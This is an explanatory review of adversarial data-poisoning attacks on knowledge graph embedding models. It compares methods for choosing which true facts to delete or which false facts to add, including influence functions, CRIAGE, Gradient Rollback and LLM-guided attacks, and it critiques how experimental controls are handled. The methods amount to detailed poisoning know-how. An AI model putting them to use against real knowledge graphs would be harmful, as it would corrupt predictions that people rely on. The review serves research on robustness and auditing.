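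Reusing the clean model's seed is unlikely to solve this problem, because editing the graph changes the batches of triples that the model trains on, so the two runs will probably diverge anyway. It is safer to train on the clean, randomly edited and attacked graphs with several seeds each and compare the averages. Retraining the clean model with a new seed is an especially useful control because it shows how far the targets fall without any edits. Neither of the 2021 studies reports this control. Using five seeds would increase the number of models in the pattern study from 124 to 620.

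### Equal budgets on dense and sparse graphs

One edit per target is a larger attack on a sparse graph than on a dense one. In Bhardwaj's examples, the WN18RR triple (date, hypernym, month) has 11 neighbours, or triples that share an entity with it, and an FB15k-237 triple that places Oprah Winfrey on the Time 100 list has 76. Deleting one neighbour removes 9% of the first target's neighbourhood and 1.3% of the second's. An attacker would need to delete seven of the second target's neighbours to remove the same share.

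Which budget to hold equal depends on the purpose of the test. If each false fact takes the attacker effort, the number of edits matters, and by that measure sparse graphs are easier to attack. A test of whether a model is more fragile on one graph than on another should use equal shares of the neighbourhood. A percentage of the whole graph suits attacks on overall accuracy but is much less informative for targeted ones. A hundred deletions are only 0.04% of the training triples in FB15k-237 and 0.12% in WN18RR, yet each may remove much of the evidence for one target.

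Density also varies within a graph. The WN18RR target whose rank changed least under one of the attacks had 146 neighbours, more than the Oprah Winfrey triple had. An average over all targets can therefore hide a vulnerable group with few neighbours. Reporting results separately for targets with few neighbours and targets with many can help reveal such a group.

### Reading one result: ComplEx on FB15k-237

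The pattern study's results for ComplEx on FB15k-237 show how much the controls matter. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested nine variants of their attack, which adds triples meant to make decoys look plausible.

| Training graph | MRR on targets | Hits@1 on targets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Random additions near the targets | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Random additions anywhere, two per target | 0.55 | 0.41 |
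| Random additions anywhere, four per target | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Attack of Zhang and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Best of the nine variants | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The best variant lowers MRR by 0.10, which the paper reports as a 17% reduction. Random additions lower it by 0.06 to 0.07, so the attacker's method accounts for only 0.03 to 0.04 of the fall. The median MRR across the nine variants is 0.55, so the typical variant does no better than random additions. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that two of their three types of attack performed much like the random baselines on this graph, and suggest that such a well-connected graph would need more additions per target.

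The remaining difference of 0.03 may well be real. It is far larger than noise if MRR on the targets varies between seeds about as little as MRR on the full test set did in Méroué and colleagues' experiments. But this is hard to confirm, because the targets are a selected subset and the table gives one value per attack with no measure of spread.

The attack clearly worked on WN18RR. The best variants cut ComplEx's MRR on the targets from 0.89 to 0.56, while random additions brought it no lower than 0.84.

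### Regression to the mean

ComplEx's MRR on FB15k-237 fell by a tenth of its value after random additions. The additions may do some real damage, but doubling their number made no difference to MRR. A likely cause of the drop is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme result to be less extreme when measured again.

Suppose every test triple has an even chance of ranking 1st or 3rd in any training run. The model's MRR is then (1 + 1/3)/2 = 0.67. A researcher selects the triples that ranked 1st as attack targets, so the targets' MRR is 1.00. If the model is retrained on the same graph without any attack, half of the targets drop to 3rd and their MRR falls to 0.67. MRR on the whole test set stays the same, because half of the triples the researcher didn't select move from 3rd to 1st.

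This explanation is an inference, since neither study reports the result of retraining a clean model. The best evidence for it is in the attribution study, where the targets all ranked first, so their MRR started at 1.00. The table shows their MRR after one random edit per target, made anywhere in the graph.

| Model | FB15k-237, deletions | FB15k-237, additions | WN18RR, deletions | WN18RR, additions |
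|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| ConvE | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TransE | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

On FB15k-237, these are at most 100 edits to a training set of 272,115 triples. If the targets' entities had an average number of triples, only about three of the 100 targets would lose even one neighbour to the deletions. Better-connected targets would be more likely to lose a neighbour but would depend less on each one. It is hard to see how such edits could cut MRR by a quarter to a third, or why adding and deleting triples would have almost the same effect.

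Two other findings fit this explanation. TransE fell least on FB15k-237, and Méroué and colleagues found that its top predictions changed least between seeds. They also found that runs mostly agree on whether the correct entity is in the top ten, even when the other candidates change. Selecting targets ranked 10th or better should therefore involve less luck than selecting those ranked first, and the random controls did fall by a smaller proportion in the pattern study.

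The small falls on WN18RR suggest that ranking first there depends less on luck. About 41% of WN18RR's test triples qualified as first-ranked targets for ComplEx, compared with 6% on FB15k-237.

This inference would be easy to test. ComplEx's targets in the pattern study made up 19% of the FB15k-237 test set. If regression to the mean alone lowered their MRR from 0.61 to 0.55, MRR on the other test triples should rise by about 0.014. Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing targets with one clean model and measuring the "before" figure on other clean models trained with new seeds, so that luck in selection doesn't inflate the starting point.

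### Other ways results can mislead

Without controls, a graph can look much more vulnerable than it is. In the attribution study, the most effective designed deletions cut ComplEx's MRR by 44% on FB15k-237 and 72% on WN18RR. They lowered MRR by only 0.09 more than random deletions near the targets did on FB15k-237, but by 0.57 more on WN18RR.

Leaky benchmarks can change which attack looks strongest. WN18 contains leaked inverse triples. On that dataset, random additions left ComplEx's MRR on the targets at 0.99, and the most effective attack in Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests exploited inverse relations. On the cleaned-up WN18RR, an attack based on symmetry did far more damage. WN18 is useful for testing sensitivity to inverse relations, but its results are a poor guide to graphs without such relations. Zhang and colleagues tested their attacks on WN18 and FB15k, which are both leaky.

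Reporting only the best of many variants also favours the attack, because the best result may be partly due to luck. *Oracle, will I ever learn?* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) illustrates how strong this effect can be with two runs of one model, each with an MRR of 0.40. Taking the better of the two ranks for every query gives an MRR of 0.70, although neither run has improved. Choosing one of nine complete runs is a much milder form of selection, since luck partly averages out over thousands of targets. A fairer test would choose the best variant on one set of targets and report its effect on another, with new seeds.

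Single runs are least reliable when there are few targets. Only 15 test triples ranked first for TransE on WN18RR, so if one of them slips to second place, MRR drops by 0.033. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, the best of the designed attacks lowered MRR by about that much more than random additions did.

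## Choosing which true facts to delete

An attacker who wants to push one prediction down by deleting a fact has a short list to choose from. The usual candidates are the training triples that mention the target's subject or object, about 75 of them for an average target in FB15k-237. The best choice is the candidate x with the greatest influence on the target triple t:

influence(x, t) = f(t) after training on the whole graph − f(t) after training without x

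Measuring the exact effect of deleting a fact requires retraining the model without it, once for each candidate. Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert (2020), in *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback*, report that a model takes about 15 minutes to train on FB15k-237 with a graphics card. At that rate, testing 75 candidates would take about 19 hours for one target and about eleven weeks for a hundred targets. Attackers instead train the model once and estimate each candidate's influence.

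### A two-number example

Suppose the attacker wants to lower DistMult's score for (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe). Karl's vector is (1, 1), the relation's is (2, 1) and Joe's is (1, 0). The gradient of the score with respect to Karl's vector is the element-wise product of the other two vectors, (2, 0). Raising Karl's first number by 0.1 would therefore raise the score by 0.2, while changing his second number would have no effect.

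Two training facts mention Karl:

| Fact | Gradient with respect to Karl's vector | Dot product with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (Karl, owns, Account42) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| (Karl, lives_in, Dublin) | (0, 3) | 0 |

Whenever training raises the score of one of these facts, it moves Karl's vector along that fact's gradient. The attacker should delete the ownership fact, because moving along its gradient also raises the target's score. Moving along the address fact's gradient does not, even though that gradient is three times as large.

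This calculation covers only Karl's vector and leaves out how the deletion would change the effects of the other training facts. The published methods differ mainly in how they handle these two omissions.

### Shifting the subject's vector

Zhang and colleagues start from where the attacker would like the subject's vector to go. The target's score falls fastest when the vector moves against the gradient, so the desired shift is

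ε* = −ε · ∂f(t)/∂s

where ε is a step size. Each candidate (s, rᵢ, oᵢ) then gets the score

η = f(s, rᵢ, oᵢ) − λ₁ f(s + ε*, rᵢ, oᵢ)

where λ₁ is a constant that the attacker sets. The first term favours deleting plausible facts, on the reasoning that these have done more to shape the vector. The second term protects facts that would still be plausible after the shift, because they help to pull the vector where the attacker wants it.

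With a step size of 0.5, Karl's vector moves from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The ownership fact's score drops from 1 to 0, and the address fact's stays at 3. If λ₁ is 1, η is 1 for the ownership fact and 0 for the address fact. For DistMult with λ₁ = 1, η always equals the dot product times the step size. If λ₁ is 0.5, the address fact has the higher η, 1.5 compared with 1, because η then also increases with a fact's own score.

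The method works with any differentiable scoring function. Choosing the deletions took 0.13 seconds per target on a laptop. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 100 randomly chosen test facts, allowing one deletion per target on WN18 and four on FB15k. The table gives MRR on the targets. TransR is related to TransE, and RESCAL is the older full-matrix model from which DistMult derives.

| Model | WN18, clean | WN18, random | WN18, chosen | FB15k, clean | FB15k, random | FB15k, chosen |
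|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| TransR | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Regression to the mean can't explain these drops, because the targets were a random sample and random deletions barely changed their MRR. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the graphs to density. Leakage probably contributes too, because a single deletion in WN18 can often remove the leaked answer.

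They also tested deletions for their indirect attack, which edits facts about the targeted entity's neighbours. The attacker works out which shift in a neighbour's vector would best move the target's vector, then scores deletions around the neighbour by how well they would produce that shift. A penalty steers the attack away from paths through entities with many facts, which dilute the effect. Five such deletions per target on WN18 lowered TransE's MRR only to 0.35, so going through neighbours to avoid suspicion makes the attack much less effective.

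### CRIAGE: letting one vector readjust

*Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) presents CRIAGE, a method that accounts for how a deletion affects the remaining facts. It considers only candidate facts that share the target's object, and assumes that deleting one changes only that object's vector.

At the end of training, the facts that mention the object pull its vector equally in all directions. Deleting one of them upsets this balance, and the vector moves until the pulls cancel again. The resulting change in the target's score is approximately

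Δf(t) ≈ −(1 − φ) zᵀ M⁻¹ z′, where M = H + φ(1 − φ) z′z′ᵀ

In DistMult, z is the element-wise product of the target's subject and relation vectors, and z′ is the same product for the deleted fact. φ is the model's probability that the deleted fact is true, and H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the object's vector alone. The formula for M comes from the case of an added fact. A strict derivation for deletions would subtract the last term, but this matters little if the object has many other facts.

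The Hessian can change which deletions look useful. If we apply the same idea to Karl's vector, leave out the φ terms, and suppose that the Hessian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the influence of the ownership fact falls from 2 to 1.33. The influence of the address fact falls from 0 to −2, so deleting the address fact would now raise the target's score.

Restricting the Hessian to one vector makes the method computationally feasible. For vectors of 200 numbers, H has 40,000 entries, whereas the Hessian for all the entity vectors in FB15k-237 would have more than eight trillion.

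To test the estimate, Pezeshkpour and colleagues deleted each neighbour of ten random targets in turn, retrained the model each time, and ranked the neighbours by their true influence. They had to use tiny graphs and vectors of ten numbers because the full influence function ran out of memory on anything larger. The table gives the rank correlation between the true and estimated rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

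| Estimate | Nations (14 entities) | Kinship (104 entities) |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's own score | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Influence function without the Hessian | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| CRIAGE | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Full influence function | 0.99 | 0.99 |

CRIAGE therefore loses little by ignoring the other vectors, at least on small graphs. The first row is evidence against any version of Zhang and colleagues' score that relies on a fact's own plausibility.

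CRIAGE requires a model whose score is a dot product with the object's vector, as in DistMult and ConvE, and whose loss treats each triple as a separate yes-or-no question. Pezeshkpour and colleagues derive a version for TransE but do not test it. The matrix must also be invertible, which they say holds in practice. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the public code on ConvE, it stopped with an error because the matrix could not be inverted.

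### Gradient Rollback: keeping a record of training

Lawrence and colleagues avoid the Hessian by recording what each fact does during training. Whenever the model takes a step on a fact x, Gradient Rollback adds the resulting change in the vectors to a running total γ(x). After training, it subtracts this total from the target's vectors θ and recomputes the target's score:

influence(x, t) ≈ f(t; θ) − f(t; θ − γ(x))

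If the steps on the ownership fact moved Karl's vector by a total of (0.4, 0), undoing them would lower the target's score by 0.8. Undoing a total movement of (0, 0.9) from the address fact would leave the score unchanged.

The record takes 3h numbers per training fact, where h is the length of a vector. On FB15k-237, that is about 55 times as many numbers as the model has parameters, although Lawrence and colleagues describe the record as about the size of the model. With vectors of 200 four-byte numbers, the record is still only 650 megabytes.

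They also prove that the expected error is smaller than a known bound on how much deleting one example can change a model trained by gradient descent. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the bound also limits the true influence, so guessing zero influence for every fact would stay within it too.

In its authors' tests, the method worked well on the small Nations graph. Deleting the top-ranked fact and retraining lowered DistMult's probability for the target in 93% of cases, compared with 54% when a random neighbouring fact was deleted. On FB15k-237, a single deletion changed DistMult's top answer for 38% of targets, barely more than the 35% for a random neighbour. With ComplEx, deleting a random neighbour did slightly better, at 69% against 65%. The method's advantage was clearer with ten deletions, which changed DistMult's top answer for 58% of targets, against 45% for random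 deletions.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that Gradient Rollback did no better than random deletions. They suggest that it ignores the target when it adds up the changes, and that it works only if the model trains on one fact at a time. The first reason seems incomplete, because the method does use the target when it recomputes the score. The second is more convincing. Lawrence and colleagues trained on one fact at a time, and for FB15k-237 they made only one pass through the data. Larger batches mix the effects of many facts in each step. Over many passes, other facts have more opportunity to compensate for a missing one, an effect that the method's record of changes cannot capture.

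### Looking for similar triples

Bhardwaj and colleagues borrow three kinds of measure from research on explaining neural networks.

Instance similarity compares the triples' feature vectors, the vectors the scoring function produces just before it adds up the coordinates. For DistMult, the feature vector is the element-wise product s ∘ r ∘ o. Since Karl's vector in the example is (1, 1), the target's feature vector is (2, 0), and those of the ownership and address facts are (1, 0) and (0, 3). The attacker deletes the neighbour most similar to the target by dot product, cosine (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) or Euclidean distance.

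Gradient similarity applies the same comparisons to the gradients of the loss on the neighbour and target triples, taken with respect to all the model's parameters. A neighbour is similar if a training step on it would change the model in much the same way as a step on the target.

Influence functions insert the inverse Hessian between the two gradients, as in Koh and Liang's general formula. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate the product of the inverse Hessian and the target's gradient from samples of the training data, which takes one pass through the data per target. They also add a damping term because the loss is not convex and its Hessian might not otherwise be safely invertible.

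The choice of similarity measure can change which fact is deleted. If Karl had another fact with the feature vector (3, 3), its dot product with the target would be 6, three times that of the ownership fact, but its cosine would be only 0.71, against 1 for the ownership fact. The dot product is larger for longer vectors, and in the experiments it was the weakest of the feature measures on most models.

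### Cheap and costly measures compared

In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, each of these methods could delete one fact per target. The targets' MRR on WN18RR was 1.00 before the deletions. The table shows their MRR after retraining and the time each method took to choose deletions for 100 DistMult targets.

| Method | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
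| Random neighbour | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Embedding shift (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| CRIAGE | 0.73 | – | error | – | 2.2 |
| Gradient Rollback | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 30 |
| Feature vectors, cosine | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Gradients, cosine | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 9.5 |
| Influence function | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 4,752 |

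For DistMult and ComplEx, choosing which facts to delete by comparing feature vectors did as much damage as using the influence function, in a tiny fraction of the time. This method failed on ConvE, whose feature vectors come out of a neural network, but gradient similarity worked there and still took far less computation than the influence function.

The Hessian can still matter. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that leaving it out ruined the ranking on Nations, where they could calculate the influence function much more accurately. Bhardwaj and colleagues could only estimate the influence function, so errors in the estimate may have cancelled the advantage of including the Hessian. They also deleted only the top candidate, and a method can pick a good first candidate while ranking the rest badly.

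CRIAGE still performed poorly when Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained DistMult with the yes-or-no loss that CRIAGE assumes, so an unsuitable loss does not explain its poor result. Deletions chosen by CRIAGE reduced MRR to 0.67, while those chosen by cosine similarity reduced it to 0.12.

They conclude that Zhang and colleagues' method works on TransE but not on multiplicative models, perhaps because a difference between scores suits an additive model. But RESCAL is also multiplicative, and one deletion reduced its MRR on WN18 to nearly zero. The leaked inverse facts in WN18 may have made the right deletion easier to find.

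On FB15k-237, no method lowered MRR by more than 0.10 beyond what deleting a random neighbour did. Choosing facts by the cosine similarity of their features gave MRRs of 0.55 to 0.63 across the four models, and choosing them by influence function gave 0.58 to 0.66, compared with 0.62 to 0.71 for random neighbours. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that predictions on this graph depend on groups of facts, so removing one fact leaves enough evidence to support the prediction. Ranking facts one at a time may also be a poor way to choose a group to delete.

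### Why feature similarity works so well on WN18RR

Such a simple measure probably works because DistMult's feature vector does not depend on the order of subject and object. A fact and its reverse therefore have the same vector. If the training graph contains the reverse of the target, its cosine similarity to the target is 1, and no other neighbour can score higher.

On WN18RR, just reversing known facts gives an MRR of 0.35, and DistMult ranks only 38% of the test triples first. So most of the targets probably have their reverse in the training graph, and the attack deletes it.

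Besides removing evidence for the target, this deletion can lower the target's score directly. Bhardwaj and colleagues train against all entities at once, so the deleted fact may become a negative example. DistMult must give the target the same score as the deleted fact, so training that lowers the deleted fact's score also lowers the target's.

TransE shows a different pattern, because it can't represent symmetric relations well. Its few top-ranked targets on WN18RR mostly involve hierarchical relations, such as "has part". For 13 of the 15, the deleted fact had the same relation as the target. Typically, the deleted fact was the link just above the target in the hierarchy.

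### Attackers who see only the graph

If the most damaging deletion is often the reverse of the target, an attacker may not need the model. In *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022) learn logical rules from the graph, such as "if A is related to B, then B is related to A". They then find the facts that would imply the target under a high-confidence rule and delete one of them.

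An attacker can also use a language model to choose which fact to delete, as in *LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The model is given the target and a numbered list of neighbouring facts, and is prompted to pick one to delete and explain why. Long lists made the model waver between options and sometimes exceeded its input limit, so a second language model first shortens the list to the facts whose text is closest to the target's. Li, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned this second model to tell true triples from false ones and gave it information about more distant parts of the graph.

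The experiment compared LLMAtKGE with the rule-based attack and with PLM-Attack, an earlier method that combines a smaller language model with random walks through the graph. The targets were test facts that all four victim models ranked first, and each attack deleted one fact per target. Each table cell gives the MRR after the attack, first for WN18RR and then for FB15k-237.

| Attack | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
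|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 0.88 / 0.66 | 0.87 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.62 | 0.73 / 0.76 |
| Rules | 0.29 / 0.63 | 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.22 / 0.59 | 0.54 / 0.66 |
| PLM-Attack | 0.29 / 0.57 | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.66 |
| LLMAtKGE | 0.21 / 0.65 | 0.21 / 0.63 | 0.14 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 0.64 |
| Influence function (white-box) | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.29 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.59 / 0.63 |

On WN18RR, the rule-based attack roughly matched or beat the white-box attack on all four models, and the two language-model attacks did so on all but TransE. This weakens the objection that deletion attacks are unrealistic because they need the victim's parameters. The attacker must still be able to read the graph and delete facts from it.

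LLMAtKGE was less effective on FB15k-237, where it barely beat random deletion in attacks on DistMult. Li, Yao and colleagues suggest that the language model had already learned much of WordNet's vocabulary in its own training, which would help only on WN18RR.

The comparison with white-box methods on ConvE also needs caution. Bhardwaj and colleagues' influence function reduced ConvE's MRR on WN18RR to 0.22, but the table lists 0.86. Because 0.86 is very close to the 0.87 they reported for feature similarity, the white-box baseline may not reflect the influence function's best performance.

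### Deletions as explanations

An attacker looks for the fact whose absence would most damage a prediction. An auditor at the bank might look for the same fact to understand why the model links Karl with Joe. If the model no longer predicts that link after retraining without (Joe, deposits_into, Account42), that record is a counterfactual explanation for the prediction.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues used CRIAGE in this way on YAGO3-10, a graph of 123,170 entities. For each prediction they found the most influential fact, then looked for patterns that recurred in more than 90% of cases. For both DistMult and ConvE, they found that the models predicted a person's children from those of the person's spouse:

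is_married_to(a, c) and has_child(c, b) ⇒ has_child(a, b)

Their patterns for DistMult included all four rules that an earlier method had extracted from the model's relation vectors. They also found a faulty pattern in ConvE, which tended to predict that something located in one country was also located in a neighbouring one. Finding such faults is useful even to people with no interest in attacks.

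Betz and colleagues take the success of their rule-based attack as evidence that logical rules can partly explain embedding models after the fact. This seems reasonable, because the rules predicted which deletions would do damage, but it doesn't show that the model applies those rules. The deposit record isn't an input when a trained KGE model scores Karl and Joe. The record affected the vectors during training, and many calculations could depend on it in the same way.

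A set of facts is a *necessary* explanation of a prediction if the prediction fails without it, and a *sufficient* one if the model would still make the prediction after learning from that set alone. A successful deletion is evidence only that the deleted facts were necessary. Suppose Joe has paid into two of Karl's accounts, and either payment is enough for the prediction. Deleting one payment leaves the prediction unchanged, so a search that deletes one fact at a time would find neither, although together they account for the prediction.

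Deleting larger sets helps with this problem but makes the explanation harder to use. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) criticises studies that compare explanations by their effectiveness without considering their length. For example, when Lawrence and colleagues deleted every fact that Gradient Rollback marked as supporting a prediction on FB15k-237, DistMult's top answer changed for 85% of targets. This took an average of about 2,900 deletions per target, too many for an auditor to make much sense of.

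Randomness in training can also change a prediction after one deletion, even if the deleted fact had no influence on it. An auditor would need to compare results across several random seeds, as in a test of an attack, before treating the fact as the reason for the prediction.

The language model's explanations need the same checking, even when they are fluent. In one of Li, Yao and colleagues' examples, the target fact links "feverish" with "pyrexia", the medical word for fever, as related word forms. LLMAtKGE selected the reverse fact for deletion, explaining that the two directions reinforce each other. That is a sensible hypothesis about the victim model, but the language model had no access to its vectors. The language model also rejected as incorrect a true statement that pyrexia is a kind of symptom, apparently because it reversed the relation.

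## Choosing which false facts to add

An attacker who adds facts can combine an entity with any relation and any other entity, which gives millions of candidates on FB15k-237, compared with a few dozen per target for an attacker who deletes facts. No published attack checks all the possible additions. Some score a random sample or search among vectors, while others start from a fact or a logical pattern that already supports the prediction.

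Additions are also at a disadvantage because the true evidence for the target stays in the graph. A false fact has to outweigh that evidence or help a wrong answer outrank the right one.

### Pulling an entity's vector away

Zhang and colleagues reuse the idea behind their deletion method. They work out the shift ε* in the subject's vector that would lower the target's score fastest, and then give each candidate (s, rⱼ, oⱼ) the score

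η⁺ = λ₂ f(s + ε*, rⱼ, oⱼ) − λ₃ f(s, rⱼ, oⱼ)

where λ₂ and λ₃ are constants. The best candidates are implausible now but would be plausible after the shift, so training on them should pull the vector the right way.

Suppose again that Karl's vector in DistMult is (1, 1) and the attacker wants to move it to (0, 1). If the relation and object vectors of a false fact multiply to (−2, 0), the fact scores −2 before the shift and 0 after it. With both constants at 1, η⁺ is 2. A fact with the product (2, 0) has an η⁺ of −2, and training on it would push Karl's first number up, away from the target of 0.

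To save time, Zhang and colleagues score only a random sample of the candidates. Choosing additions still took 3.36 seconds per target, compared with 0.13 seconds for deletions. A bigger sample might not help much. When Bhardwaj and colleagues reimplemented the attack for their study of relation patterns, DistMult's MRR on FB15k-237 targets was 0.53 with 5% of the candidates and 0.55 with 20%. The accuracy of the score may limit the attack more than the sampling does.

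Zhang and colleagues allowed six additions per target on WN18 and eight on FB15k. The table gives MRR on 100 randomly chosen targets.

| Model | WN18, clean | WN18, random | WN18, chosen | FB15k, clean | FB15k, random | FB15k, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| TransR | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

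The attack clearly works on WN18, although six additions damaged TransE less than a single deletion, which cut its MRR to 0.11. On FB15k, TransE's MRR was 0.24 with either chosen or random additions, but its Hits@10 was slightly lower with the chosen ones (0.42 against 0.46).

### Going through a neighbour

The indirect attack adds facts about an entity near the target instead of about the target's own entities. The attacker first decides how the neighbour's vector should move. In DistMult, the best direction is the element-wise product of ε* and the vector of the relation that connects the two entities. If "owns" is (1, 1) and Account42 is (1, 0), then to shift Karl by (−1, 0), the attacker should shift Account42 in the same direction. As Account42's first number falls, the ownership fact stops keeping Karl's first number high.

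The attacker then scores each possible addition around the neighbour by

ψ = η⁺ − λ log(n_mean + n_max)

where n_mean and n_max are the average and largest numbers of facts about the entities along the path. The second term is the penalty for well-connected entities.

This indirect attack was weaker than direct additions, even with much larger budgets. On WN18, twenty indirect additions per target lowered TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.32, while six direct additions lowered it to 0.21. On FB15k, sixty indirect additions per target lowered it from 0.26 to 0.23, while random indirect additions lowered it to 0.25. The indirect approach is meant to avoid detection, but adding sixty facts about one neighbour would increase the number of facts about an average FB15k entity by about three quarters, so a careful attacker would spread them over several neighbours.

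### Searching among vectors

CRIAGE, the method of Pezeshkpour and colleagues, offers a way round the missing gradient. It considers only false facts (s′, r′, o) that share the target's object, and estimates the change in the target's score as

Δf(t) ≈ (1 − φ) zᵀ M⁻¹ z′

This is the deletion formula with the sign reversed. The false fact affects the formula only through z′, its combined subject and relation vector, and its current probability φ, which depends on z′. The attacker can therefore treat z′ as a freely adjustable vector and follow the gradient to the value that lowers the target's score most.

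That vector must then be decoded into a fact. Pezeshkpour and colleagues train a small neural network, the inverter, to recover the subject and relation from their combined vector. It recovered both correctly for 89.5% of test pairs with DistMult on WordNet data and 98.0% with ConvE on YAGO3-10, where a full search would cover about 4.5 million candidates per target. However, these test pairs came from real facts. The optimised z′ may lie far from the vector of any real pair, and the decoded fact could then be much less harmful than estimated.

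A variant called CRIAGE-FT finds the false fact that the model ranks just behind the target and looks for an addition that raises the false fact's score. The table shows Hits@1 in per cent, with one addition for every fact in the test set.

| Additions | DistMult, WN18 | ConvE, WN18 | DistMult, YAGO3-10 | ConvE, YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 93.3 | 37.0 | 41.2 |
| Random | 91.1 | 90.1 | 34.9 | 38.4 |
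| Lower the target | 86.4 | 87.8 | 29.1 | 36.9 |
| Raise the runner-up | 79.2 | 80.0 | 27.7 | 33.2 |
| Whichever has the larger estimate | 77.9 | 79.1 | 26.9 | 31.9 |

Raising the runner-up did more damage in all four cases. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that a false fact is easier to move because the graph contains no evidence about it. Since the targets are the whole test set, the choice of targets can't explain the drops. The larger figure in their summary, a drop of 50.7 points on YAGO3-10, comes from 100 facts that the model had narrowly ranked first, and adding random facts alone caused a drop of 12.4 points on those.

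In later tests, CRIAGE was about as effective as adding random facts near the target. Bhardwaj and colleagues found in their attribution study that DistMult's MRR was 0.98 on WN18RR and 0.66 on FB15k-237 after CRIAGE's additions, compared with 0.99 and 0.65 after the random ones.

### Altering an influential fact

The attribution study uses a shorter search. The attacker finds the training fact with the most influence on the target, as for a deletion, and adds a copy with one entity replaced. If the influential fact is (Karl, owns, Account42), the attacker keeps Karl and "owns" and replaces Account42 with the entity least similar to it. Choosing the replacement takes one comparison per entity, or about 14,500 on FB15k-237.

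With "owns" at (1, 1) and Account42 at (1, 0), the least similar entity by cosine would point towards (−1, 0). Training on the new fact pulls Karl's first number down, but the true fact is still in the training set and pulls it up, so the two effects partly cancel.

The results are consistent with this. On WN18RR, the best version of the attack lowered MRR from 1.00 to between 0.86 and 0.89 for DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, whereas deleting an influential fact lowered it to between 0.17 and 0.28. For TransE, no version did better than adding random facts near the target. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that adding a false "has part" fact above a hierarchical target leaves the true hierarchy intact, so TransE can still use it.

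### Raising a decoy

Another option is to raise a decoy, such as (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob), above the target. Adding it to the graph would achieve nothing in a test, because filtered ranking removes known facts from the list. In the pattern study, the attacker instead adds facts from which the model should infer the decoy:

- Symmetry: a relation that holds in one direction also holds in the other, so the attacker adds (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl).
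- Inversion: one relation is the reverse of another, as with "owns" and "is_owned_by". The attacker adds (Bob, r′, Karl), where r′ is the closest thing to an inverse of "affiliated_with".
- Composition: two steps imply a third relation. The attacker adds (Karl, r₁, X) and (X, r₂, Bob).

This splits one large search into small ones. For symmetry, the attacker only has to choose Bob. For inversion, the attacker also looks for a relation vector r′ whose element-wise product with r is close to 1 in every coordinate or, in TransE, whose sum with r is close to 0. For composition, the attacker looks for the pair of relations whose product (or sum, in TransE) is closest to r. With 237 relations, there are only 56,169 pairs.

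Bhardwaj and colleagues try three ways of choosing the decoy. The first takes the wrong answer ranked just below the target, and the second takes the entity least similar to the true answer. The third uses a soft truth score, which measures how well a rule holds when its premise has plausibility p and its conclusion has plausibility q:

soft truth = pq − p + 1

If the premise has plausibility p = 0.9 and the conclusion has plausibility q = 0.2, the score is 0.28, so the model violates the rule and the attacker can exploit that. In DistMult, the premise and conclusion of a symmetry rule always have the same plausibility, so the score becomes p² − p + 1. This is lowest at p = 0.5, so the method picks the rival for which the model is most uncertain.

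For composition, the attacker must also choose X, and picks the one with the highest soft truth. That score is 1 − p₁p₂(1 − q), where p₁ and p₂ are the plausibilities of the two added facts. Since q is the same for every X, the method in effect chooses the X whose two facts are jointly least plausible under the model. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this step could be improved.

### How symmetry affects each model

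In DistMult the attack is almost unavoidable. Let Karl be s = (1, 2), the relation r = (1, 0.5) and Bob o′ = (2, 1). Then

f(s, r, o′) = 1 × 1 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 3

and f(o′, r, s) is also 3, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. Training on the added fact (o′, r, s) raises its score, and the decoy's score rises by exactly the same amount. If a training step moves Bob's vector to (2.1, 1.1) and leaves the others alone, both facts score 3.2. Joe, at 3.1, was ahead of Bob and is now behind.

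ComplEx can in principle avoid this through r″, the imaginary part of the relation's vector. For example, with a single coordinate where r′ = 0 and r″ = 1, a fact that scores 1 has a reverse that scores −1. Training on the reverse would then lower the decoy's score.
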